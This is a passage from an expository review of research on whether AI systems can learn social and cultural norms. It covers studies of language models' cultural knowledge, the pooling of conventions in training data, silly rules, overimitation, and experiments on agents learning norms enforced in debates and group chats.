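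*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models let personal preference decide in 15.3% of answers about what was socially appropriate and 32.6% of answers about what they would personally do. People's answers to the two questions also differed, but by less. The gap does not necessarily mean that models don't know the customs, because a person can know a custom and choose not to follow it. The study recorded only stated choices, which may differ from what a model does in a task.

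A robot must also recognise a situation that nobody has described to it. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about norms such as queueing and knocking before entering a room, and comic strips of the same stories. The models answered questions about the written stories more accurately than questions about the comic strips. The strips were reasonably clear, since two outside evaluators, who each checked the strips for one norm, agreed with the researchers on about 96% of the answers. These norms are familiar in many countries, so the models probably had difficulty reading the scenes.

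### Naming the country or using its language

In the main test of 90 societies, the models missed most of the differences even though every prompt named the society. In the taarof test, removing the words "in Iran" from the scenarios hardly changed the scores of the three larger models, which suggests that they had made little use of the information. But scores fell by 11.7 percentage points for Llama 3 and 4.5 for Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text.

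Using the local language helped much more with taarof. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in situations where taarof was expected. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. All five still scored below the native speakers.

The benefit was smaller for ratings of everyday conduct. When Eriksson and colleagues used local languages for 16 societies, the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also spread further apart, but not always in the right direction. A language narrows down the possible societies without identifying one. For example, respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' ratings, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

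The results for taboos are partly the opposite. He and colleagues found that models tended to break taboos more often when the culture was close to the one associated with the prompt's language, and were more cautious about cultures that seemed foreign. The study used only English, Chinese and Spanish, so it does not show how the models would behave in the local languages of most of the 77 countries and territories.

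A user can also state the custom in the prompt. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested what happens when the stated norm contradicts the documented one. Models usually followed the prompt when they had not learned the country's custom, and resisted far more often when they had. Instructions can therefore fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but the model then has no way to tell whether an instruction is correct.

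### Were the models told?

A language model that declines the first cup of coffee may have inferred the custom from thousands of Persian conversations, or its training text may have included a travel guide that says to decline. In the second case, its success is not evidence that a machine can infer conventions from behaviour. Either source may be enough for accepting coffee politely, but the difference matters for conventions that nobody has written down, such as how large a gap to leave between cars in a particular city, which a model would have to infer from behaviour.

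Some evidence suggests that models depend heavily on explicit discussion of conventions. In the 90-society test, GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Stories and transcripts from every country are full of people talking, so a model that learned mainly from depicted conduct should have had plenty of material on it. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more openly. The study covered only 15 behaviours, and other differences between them may contribute to the gap.

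The taboo results suggest the same thing. He and colleagues gathered the taboos from websites that described them. A model that had learned a taboo from people's behaviour might follow it without being able to state it, much as native speakers follow grammatical rules they have never studied. More often, the models could state a taboo but didn't follow it.

Other findings are harder to explain by explicit rules. Few etiquette guides discuss doing a jigsaw puzzle on a bus, yet models accurately predicted American ratings for hundreds of such combinations of behaviour and setting. The models must have generalised, although broad considerations such as noise and privacy may account for much of their success.

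The effect of Persian prompts is better evidence of learning from conduct. If the models had relied on a rule about Iran, mentioning Iran should have been enough for them to apply it. Instead, the larger models improved when the conversation itself was in Persian. Imitation would explain this, because a model that continues a Persian text should write what Persian writers tend to write next. But Persian text also contains advice on manners, so the models could have learned from that too. Dorna, which had extra training on Persian text, scored about the same as Llama 3 in English and gained slightly less from the switch to Persian, so training on more text in a language does not necessarily teach a model its conventions.

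An older study of Chinese conversations adds a little support for the value of examples over rules. *RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 512 dialogues written by people and 8,746 written by ChatGPT, all based on scenarios that set out the relevant norms. Training on ChatGPT's dialogues alone did not make models better at detecting norm violations, but adding a small number of human dialogues did. The human dialogues were more varied and may have contained details of conduct that the rules left out. They may also have helped simply by matching the style of human conversation.

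None of these studies controlled the models' training data. Leibo and colleagues propose testing for a convention by changing the records and checking whether the behaviour changes with them, which would separate the two explanations. An engineer could train one model on Persian conversations with every explicit statement about taarof removed, and another on those statements alone. If the first model still declined the coffee, it would have learned the custom from examples of people following it.

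## What goes wrong when behaviour from several cultures is pooled?

Most training data mixes behaviour from several cultures, often without labels showing which culture each record came from. A model can learn this mixture accurately and still behave wrongly in every culture that contributed to it.

### Left, right and the middle of the road

Suppose a company trains a car on recordings of drivers from around the world, 60% of whom keep right and 40% of whom keep left. All the drivers follow their local rule, but nobody noted which country each recording came from. The company then sells the car in the same countries, in the same proportions as the recordings.

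Suppose a car learns from recordings in which 60% of drivers keep right and 40% keep left. If it always takes the most common action, it will keep right and be wrong in every left-driving country. If it chooses at random in the recorded proportions, it will reproduce the recordings perfectly but match the local rule only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it averages the positions, counting right as +1 and left as −1, it will get 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and drive near the middle of the road, where none of the recorded drivers went.

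| How the car chooses | Correct in right-driving countries | Correct in left-driving countries | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commonest action** | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| **Random choice for each trip** | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| **Average position** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Any of these, with the country known** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A common training rule can make a self-driving car average conflicting conventions. Suppose 60% of recorded drivers keep right, at position +1, and 40% keep left, at −1. Engineers penalise the car by the square of its distance from the recorded driver's position. Always keeping right gives an average penalty of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6. Driving at +0.2, near the middle of the road, gives 0.96, the lowest possible. A car trained to predict the probability of each side would avoid the middle, but it would still have to pick a side.

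More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the 60% more precise. Identifying the country the car is in solves the problem. All the recordings from that country agree, so taking the most common action, choosing one at random and averaging them all give the same result.

### Hidden context in people's preferences

The country in this example is what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context. It affects what people do, but the learner never receives it. They studied how hidden context affects a method that companies use to train chatbots, in which people compare two replies and choose the better one.

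The usual method gives each reply *a* a single score *u*(*a*). It fits the scores to people's comparisons using the same rule for erratic choices as inverse reinforcement learning, so the log odds that people prefer *a* to *b* are *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*). When people disagree because of something missing from the method's data, each reply still gets one score for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, these scores rank replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that uses the share of comparisons each reply wins, averaged over all the replies it could face.

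Suppose people are ranking how many times a robot host should offer more food. Sixty per cent come from households where "no" means no, and they rank one offer first, two second and five last. The other 40% come from households where guests decline once out of politeness, and they rank two offers first, five second and one last.

| Policy | Wins against one offer | Wins against two offers | Wins against five offers | Average |
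|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One offer** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Two offers** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **Five offers** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The robot learns to make two offers to everybody, although most people prefer one. If the raters had never seen the five-offer policy, which nobody ranks first, a single offer would have won by 60% to 40%.

The majority could also get its way by lying. If its members claimed to like two offers least, the averages would be 60% for one offer, 50% for five and 40% for two. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have this incentive to misreport.

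Two offers may be a tolerable compromise at dinner, but in other cases the minority has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 50. The average gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour not mentioning it. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

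Pooling does less harm when the hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit under fairly mild conditions. Customs don't fit this case because they move a whole group towards the same option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tried this on a dataset in which some comparisons judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% when it trained on both. The method thus detected, without any labels, that something was missing, but it could not identify what. This experiment did not test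 the method on a mixture of cultures.

The spread also lets a machine be cautious by choosing an option that scores acceptably even in bad cases. A car that did not know which country it was in might then slow down or stop instead of picking a side of the road.

### Whose behaviour is in the data?

The company in the driving example at least had recordings in the right proportions, but text from the internet over-represents people who are rich, educated and online.

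In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared a language model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The survey is a long-running international study of attitudes to subjects such as religion, family and politics. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each question. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-3.5.

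The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The further a nation was from the United States on a measure of cultural distance, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause. They also note that companies adjust their models after training to avoid giving offence, and that societies disagree about what is offensive.

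The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. It also describes a model's default answer, and a model that gives the whole world one answer is in the same position as the car. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tested naming the country in the prompt as a remedy. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), this improved later GPT models' answers for 71–81% of countries but did not remove the Western default.

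A model may give similar answers for different countries even when the country is named. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for nearly all countries clustered near the middle of the scale.

A test of newer models was more encouraging. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. They plotted the results on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

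The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When no country was named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' true positions, so the models would have done better answering with the world average. When the country was named, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Only three of eight comparisons showed evidence that the models placed countries too close together. Accuracy still varied a good deal, and four of the five countries the models placed least accurately were in East and Southeast Asia.

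This seems to conflict with the 90-society test of everyday norms, where current models missed most of the differences between named societies. One possible reason is that the World Values Survey has published results for decades, so they may be in the models' training data. Another is that each position on the map combines answers to several questions, which lets some errors cancel, whereas the norms test compared individual scenarios.

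Results for moral values have been worse, though with older models. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. According to *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models, which included GPT-4o, overestimated how strongly people hold moral concerns in Western countries and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Using local languages did not remove the pattern. The main human sample came from an online survey, so it may over-represent educated and well-connected people, but a second dataset from 63 countries gave similar results.

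Coverage is also uneven within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models questions from the European Social Survey and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely their answers matched those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On average, the models better matched people who were richer, more educated or less religious. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, and people who did not feel part of the ethnic majority scored 0.01 below it. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was larger, at 0.09. On questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, most models either refused to answer or supported equal rights, which may explain part of the pattern.

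### How stable are these measurements?

All these studies treat a model's survey answers as evidence of whose views it has learned. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the answers can depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions.

In one study, researchers gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation. In some versions they reversed the order of the answer options, and in others they asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers typically varied between countries by 0.114. The changes in presentation often shifted the models' answers by more than that, so reversing the options could change which country a model appeared to resemble.

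In a separate test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries. When it had to choose a side, it appeared to value some nationalities above others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

Khan and colleagues also found that naming a country in the prompt had erratic effects on the models' answers. With a standard prompt, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as people's answers differed between countries. With a prompt tuned on human answers, they still differed about twice as much. Part of this gap may arise because a model set to give nearly the same answer every time can only choose one of the scale's four points, while a country's average can fall anywhere between them.

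Daryani and colleagues avoided that problem by asking each model what percentage of people would choose each option, and averaging ten replies. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which rewording the question hardly changed such estimates, with correlations above 0.96. The results from Daryani and colleagues are therefore probably steadier than those Khan and colleagues criticised. But they measure whether a model can describe a country, and a model may describe a custom correctly without following it. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) came a little closer to ordinary use by asking GPT-4o to write texts such as editorials and social media posts as someone from a given country. Between 29% and 40% of what it wrote took no clear position on the survey question.

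### Moving a driving system to another country

Suppose a company has trained a self-driving car in Britain and wants to sell it in France. It could label the data by country, train a separate model for France, adjust the British model with French data, or have the car infer the local rule from its surroundings.

The easiest remedy is to label each training record with its country. The car can then use satellite positioning to identify the country it is in and choose the correct side of the road. But if every record came from Britain, the car cannot have learned what the label "France" implies. Engineers could create practice examples by mirroring the British recordings, so that the cars in them keep right. This would work for lanes and roundabouts, though it would also reverse the writing on signs. It would fail for rules that have no mirror image. In most American states, for example, drivers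 may turn right at a red light after stopping, but British drivers may not turn left at one.

Training a separate model for each country keeps the conventions apart but divides the data. If a company has 1,000 hours of driving spread evenly over ten countries, each model has to learn everything from 100 hours, including behaviour that is the same everywhere, such as braking for a child. A single model with a country label can learn braking from all 1,000 hours and use the label only where the countries differ.

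Local fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller amount of local data. The taarof experiments suggest that this can work well for language models. The risk for a car is that it won't learn rules that seldom apply. Fifty hours of driving in France would contain thousands of examples of keeping right but perhaps none of a particular kind of junction, where the car might still do what it learned in Britain. A fine-tuned car may also lose some of its British habits, which matters if its owner drives it back to Britain.

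The car can also infer the convention from context. Real recordings usually include a view of the road, which gives some clue to the country. Suppose the car has learned from the pooled records that 40% of drivers keep left, and that one driver in ten is on the wrong side at any given moment. In an unknown country, it sees a car on the left. The odds in favour of "keep left" rise from 4:6 to 36:6, a probability of 86%. A second car on the left raises the probability to 98%. The pooled records thus provide a reasonable first guess, which the car corrects within seconds.

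On an empty road at night, a car may have no other drivers to observe, so the map's label for which side to drive on is more useful. When there is traffic, the car can check the label against it. If the label is "left" but the traffic is keeping to the right, the car should at least slow down.

Whichever remedy a company uses, its overall success rate can hide a failure to learn local rules. If 2% of a car's decisions depend on a local rule, a car that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 98%. To show whether the car had learned the local rules, a company's figures for a move between countries would need to count those decisions separately.

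### What a group label leaves out

A model can use the country label to predict which side of the road people drive on, because almost everyone in a country drives on the same side, but few other customs are as uniform.

Suppose that 70% of households in one country expect guests to refuse food once, and 30% do in another. A robot waiter that serves both countries equally and has no information about its location will be right half the time. Given the country, it can follow the local majority and be right 70% of the time. But its mistakes will fall on the same 30% of households at every meal, whereas random guessing would get some of each household's meals right.

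In the onion-sharing study, most of the variation was within the two groups, as Oliveira and colleagues found. Wightman and colleagues' results suggest the same for Europe. A person's country accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a model's answers matched theirs. Fifteen other characteristics, including education, income and religion, together accounted for roughly as much. Country and these characteristics together left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

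The study did not measure how well a label predicts someone's customs, but it suggests that adding labels has limits. Adding labels also means collecting people's religion, income and ethnicity, and it divides the data into smaller groups whose averages are less reliable.

A label becomes a stereotype when a machine treats the group's average as a fact about each member. As in the town with two customs, the robot should treat the 70% only as a starting estimate. If the average is wrong, as it seems to have been for many countries in Zewail and colleagues' study, the robot has more to unlearn.

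Some situations have no single correct cultural label. The US Virgin Islands belong to the United States, but people there drive on the left. A married couple may come from two different countries and host guests from a third. Bravansky and colleagues argue that fixed survey values miss this kind of variation, and that designers should ask which values matter to people in each use.

The date of a record is also hidden context, so pooling records from different years has the same effect as pooling records from different countries. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. Suppose a car had learned from the previous 20 years of Swedish recordings, with an equal number from each year, labelled with the country but not the date. If the recordings continued at the same rate, "keep left" would remain the most common action until 1987, unless the car gave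 recent recordings more weight.

Language models have a milder version of this problem. Daryani and colleagues compared the models' current picture of each country with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. On average, the best-fitting survey was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

They also asked the models about each country at several dates, to see whether the estimates changed as people's answers had. In the ten countries where answers had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. In six other countries, answers had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

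## Can observation tell an enforced norm from a habit?

Even records with the right place and date may not show which of a group's habits are norms. People do some things regularly because others would disapprove if they stopped, and other things because they enjoy them or have never thought of doing anything else. A newcomer who only counts actions sees the same pattern in both cases.

### Why frequency is not enough

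Suppose a robot watches 100 dinners in one town. At 95 of them, the guest refuses the first offer of more food, and at 95 the guest has coffee at the end. The robot also notes how people react to the few guests who do something else:

| Habit | Guests who followed it | Guests who did not | Of those, how many met visible disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing the first offer** | 95 | 5 | 4 |
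| **Having coffee** | 95 | 5 | 0 |

A behavioural clone trained on the guests' actions would learn both habits equally well. It could not learn that a guest may skip the coffee but not the refusal, because the only evidence for that is how other people reacted when a guest skipped one of them.

Evidence of enforcement is scarce when people rarely break a rule. If 1% of guests break a rule and others show disapproval in 40% of those cases, the robot will see disapproval once per 250 guests on average. If nobody breaks the rule, the robot will never see disapproval.

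Many sanctions are also easy to miss. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) lists silence, avoidance, withdrawal of cooperation and exclusion among the usual ones, and none of these shows the offender which rule they broke. A disapproving host may simply not invite the guest again. Dinners have no score like the one that showed which interactions had gone well in Yang and colleagues' crossing game.

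### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a machine would miss a large class of norms, called silly rules, if it worked out which actions are useful and assumed that people enforce those. A rule is silly in this sense if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with most dress codes. Following an important rule does bring such a benefit. For example, obeying a ban on speeding makes accidents less likely. The rule to keep right is arbitrary but not silly, because a driver who breaks it endangers others.

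Silly rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an AI system learning to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. According to the ethnographers they cite, Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A system that used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the purpose of these practices might keep the steps that help an arrow fly and drop the rest.

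The best evidence that Awá norms govern arrow-making is the treatment of one man who made much longer arrows than usual, with brightly coloured feathers. Others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. His case is more informative than any number of ordinary arrows, but it is only one case. The ethnographers also saw his arrows as one of several signs that he had drifted from Awá ways, so people may have had other reasons to avoid him.

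Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why a group might benefit from such rules. Members need to know whether others will step in when someone breaks an important rule, and important rules may not come up often enough to show this. Silly rules give them more chances to find out. In the researchers' model, each interaction works as follows:

1. Two members meet an outsider who may break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander.
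2. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher.
3. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.
4. Members update their estimates of how many punishers the group has, and decide whether to stay. Anyone who leaves gets 0 from then on.

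If a share θ of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 to the victim. Ignoring the small disadvantage of being a punisher, staying in the group is worthwhile when θ is above one half. Suppose θ is really 60%, and a new member also estimates 60%, but with only about two observations' worth of evidence (1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers). Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3 = 40%, so the member could leave a good group because of one unlucky meeting. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, the member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, and the estimate soon settles near 60%.

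The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members with weak estimates like this one. When punishers lost little by signalling that they would punish, about three quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules survived to the end, with about half their members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster. When members already had a firm and accurate estimate, silly rules burdened groups without helping them.

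The argument depends on the model's built-in assumption that people who punish breaches of silly rules also punish breaches of important ones. If the people who enforce the dress code ignore theft, compliance with the dress code is a misleading sign that the rule against theft is enforced.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) simulated agents that gathered berries, one type of which reduced the value of later meals after a delay. In one version of the game, eating that berry marked an agent, and others earned points by punishing marked agents. A second version also marked agents that ate a harmless berry. The extra taboo helped the agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. But the program supplied the marks, so the agents never had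 to work out which acts the group prohibited.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can vary arbitrarily between groups, so a machine should expect to relearn the dress code in a new place but not the ban on dangerous driving. They also argue that when a machine cannot follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. But it can't identify the silly rules from sanctions alone, because a group may enforce silly and important rules equally.

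### Why children copy useless steps

Children also have to learn customs whose purpose they cannot see, and they often copy more than they need to, which psychologists call overimitation. Horner and Whiten first observed it in children aged three and four, who watched someone use both useful and useless actions to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied both, although they could see how the box worked. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes how chimpanzees in the same task were good at getting the reward without the useless steps. Later studies found overimitation in adults and in several cultures but not in other primates, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

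Researchers disagree about why people copy useless steps. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children copy a useless step because they take it for a norm. Other psychologists think children assume that anything an adult does on purpose must be necessary. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports a lot of such copying by children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and suggests that social motives cannot readily explain it. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* that ordinary trial-and-error learning can produce ritual copying without deliberation.

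*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* lists several cues that affect whom and when children copy, including the demonstrator's age, familiarity and trustworthiness. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes an experiment in which children copied a useless action less often when the demonstrator used different tools for the useless and useful actions, perhaps because this made it easier to judge the two separately.

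Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Keupp and four co-authors, in which preschoolers copied useless actions less when copying had a downside. This suggests that at least some preschoolers know they can leave those actions out, since a child who thought they were necessary would have to perform them anyway.

### A newcomer locked out of a debate

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models have normative competence, which is the ability to find out from interaction which norms a community enforces, and to follow them. They placed a newcomer in a small community that already had a norm:

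1. Three agents answer a hard multiple-choice question. Two are established members, both run by GPT-5 Nano, and the third is the newcomer, run by Gemma 3 4B.
2. Over three rounds, the agents exchange their reasoning and revise their answers.
3. The established members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

The newcomer is a small model that gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning, so it has a reason to comply. It debates 50 questions in each test. At first it only watches, then it takes part more and more often.

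The researchers used 48 norms, most of which were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Thirty-eight were simple instructions about form, such as "include a check mark" or "use the word *true* exactly twice". The other ten required invented words, for example beginning with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". A few norms, such as opening with "Great question!", are familiar chatbot habits.

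The first newcomer had a record of its last ten debates and nothing else to help it. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

| Module | How it works | Does it learn from refusals? |
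|---|---|---|
| **Direct Edit** | Rewrites the draft to match earlier conversations between members | No |
| **Infer + Edit** | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the draft to fit | No |
| **Contrastive** | Compares members' conversations with those in which the newcomer met a refusal, states the rule and rewrites the draft | Yes |
| **Theory of Mind** | Estimates what each member believes the norm to be and whether that member is enforcing it, then rewrites the draft | Yes |

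All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable, with an average success rate of 61%. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time when it used Gemma 4 31B, but 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Success also depended on the type of norm:

| Type of norm | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| **Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase** | 61% |
| **Use a word at least a certain number of times** | 42% |
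| **Replace a word with an invented one** | 30% |
| **Use a word an exact number of times** | 17% |

These figures depend on both whether a model inferred the norm and whether it could apply it. A model may have worked out that every message must contain "true" exactly twice and then miscounted. Some differences have no obvious explanation. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit opened messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but opened them with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm instead.

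Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough and that an agent needs some mechanism that attends to norms. Their comparison does not fully support this, because the agents' instructions also differed. The memory-only newcomer's instructions did not mention norms, and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to talk. The instructions for Infer + Edit said that the members followed some criterion and gave unhelpful replies to anyone who didn't. The Theory of Mind module's instructions even suggested looking for small symbols and emoticons.

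The memory-only newcomer may therefore have failed because it was not told that a norm might exist. People joining a group usually know that it has its own customs. Adding this to the memory-only instructions would show how much of the gap comes from the modules' design.

### Quirks copied along with the norm

In a second experiment, the established members also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member writes everything in lower case and the other uses a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomer only has to include the smiley face and can ignore the other two habits.

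The modules also copied the quirks. The better a model followed the norm, the more quirks it copied, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the module learned "velmish" instead. The two modules that learned from refusals copied the quirks somewhat less.

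The test's design may partly explain this. Direct Edit was instructed to match the communication patterns in earlier conversations, and those patterns include quirks. Copying everything was also a sensible strategy, because it satisfied the norm and there was no penalty for including the quirks.

However, a newcomer that copies everything never finds out which part mattered. In the lightning example, it has four candidates for the norm. It could send a message with only the lightning symbol and the star. If the others respond, the norm is one of those two, and one more message with a single symbol will show which. Two messages are enough if there is only one norm and the members always enforce it. The modules could not run such a test because they could edit a message only to fit their best guess. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the community would have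 refused a message without a given feature.

The researchers then changed the setup so that copying left the newcomer less room to answer. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the established members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet takes up about 110 words, so a newcomer that opened with one would have used over half its limit before starting to answer.

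Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying when they should have become selective, as the preschoolers did. The falls were largest where models had copied the most in the earlier test, which supports that reading. Language models tend to produce some of the quirks anyway, such as numbered steps, so some of the wasted words may not have been imitation.

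The newcomer was a very small model by 2026 standards, and the models in the modules were much weaker than the strongest available. Gemma 4 31B followed norms much better than the other two, so a stronger model might do better still, though better models also copied more in this experiment. All the norms concerned the form of a written message and applied one at a time. The experiment did not test norms about when to speak or what to leave unsaid.

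### Norms in group chats

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests models on norms closer to everyday life. In each scenario, a model joins a group chat with three or four other participants, played by Gemini 3 Flash, who follow an unstated norm. In one, students react to exam results, and the custom is to meet bad news with dark humour instead of sympathy. If the model breaks the norm, the others might object directly, mock the model or ignore it.

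The researchers ran 1,000 chats with each of six models. They measured how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising or changing its tone. They also measured the correlation between how many times a model had seen others follow the norm before first breaking it and how often it broke the norm after that. A negative correlation means that models that had seen the norm followed more often before their first violation broke it less often afterwards.

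| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 84% | −0.33 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 80% | −0.24 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 72% | −0.05 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | 66% | −0.04 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 62% | −0.02 |
| **Mistral Medium 3.1** | 58% | 0.01 |

Only the correlations for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are distinguishable from zero. Jacniacki and Bilski take this as evidence that the two frontier models adapted to the norms they saw, but the models' habits could also explain it. A model will break a norm that goes against its habits early, before it has seen many examples, and will probably keep breaking it. It will break a norm that nearly fits its habits late and rarely. This would produce a negative correlation even if the model learned nothing. The other four models faced the same scenarios without showing the pattern, which is evidence against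 this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because their habits may be different.

Backing down is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an apology counts as backing down and a model can apologise without knowing what it did wrong. Models backed down after 80% of direct objections but only 61% of mocking replies, so they seem to have missed some of the less explicit sanctions.

The most useful part of the test gave groups opposing norms, with some expecting first names and a casual tone and others expecting titles. On average, the models complied 99% of the time when the norm was informal and 64% of the time when it was formal, and the gap for each model was between 27 and 44 percentage points. The 99% is therefore little evidence of learning, because the models would have written informally anyway. Reversing the norm separates a model's habits from what it has learned about the group,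 much as mirroring the map does for simulated cars. The models also favoured written replies over simple reactions and long answers over short ones, though these gaps were smaller.

The chats were short, in English and entirely artificial. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the results, and Jacniacki and Bilski warn that it may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family.

### How much disapproval to expect

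A machine that learns from reactions also needs an estimate of how often people react to a breach. If strangers usually say nothing, their silence is weak evidence that they approve.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models share people's expectations about how others react. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday situations from Reddit, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 people how family and close friends, acquaintances and strangers would react, and how they should. The choices ranged from doing nothing to gossip, confrontation and informing the authorities.

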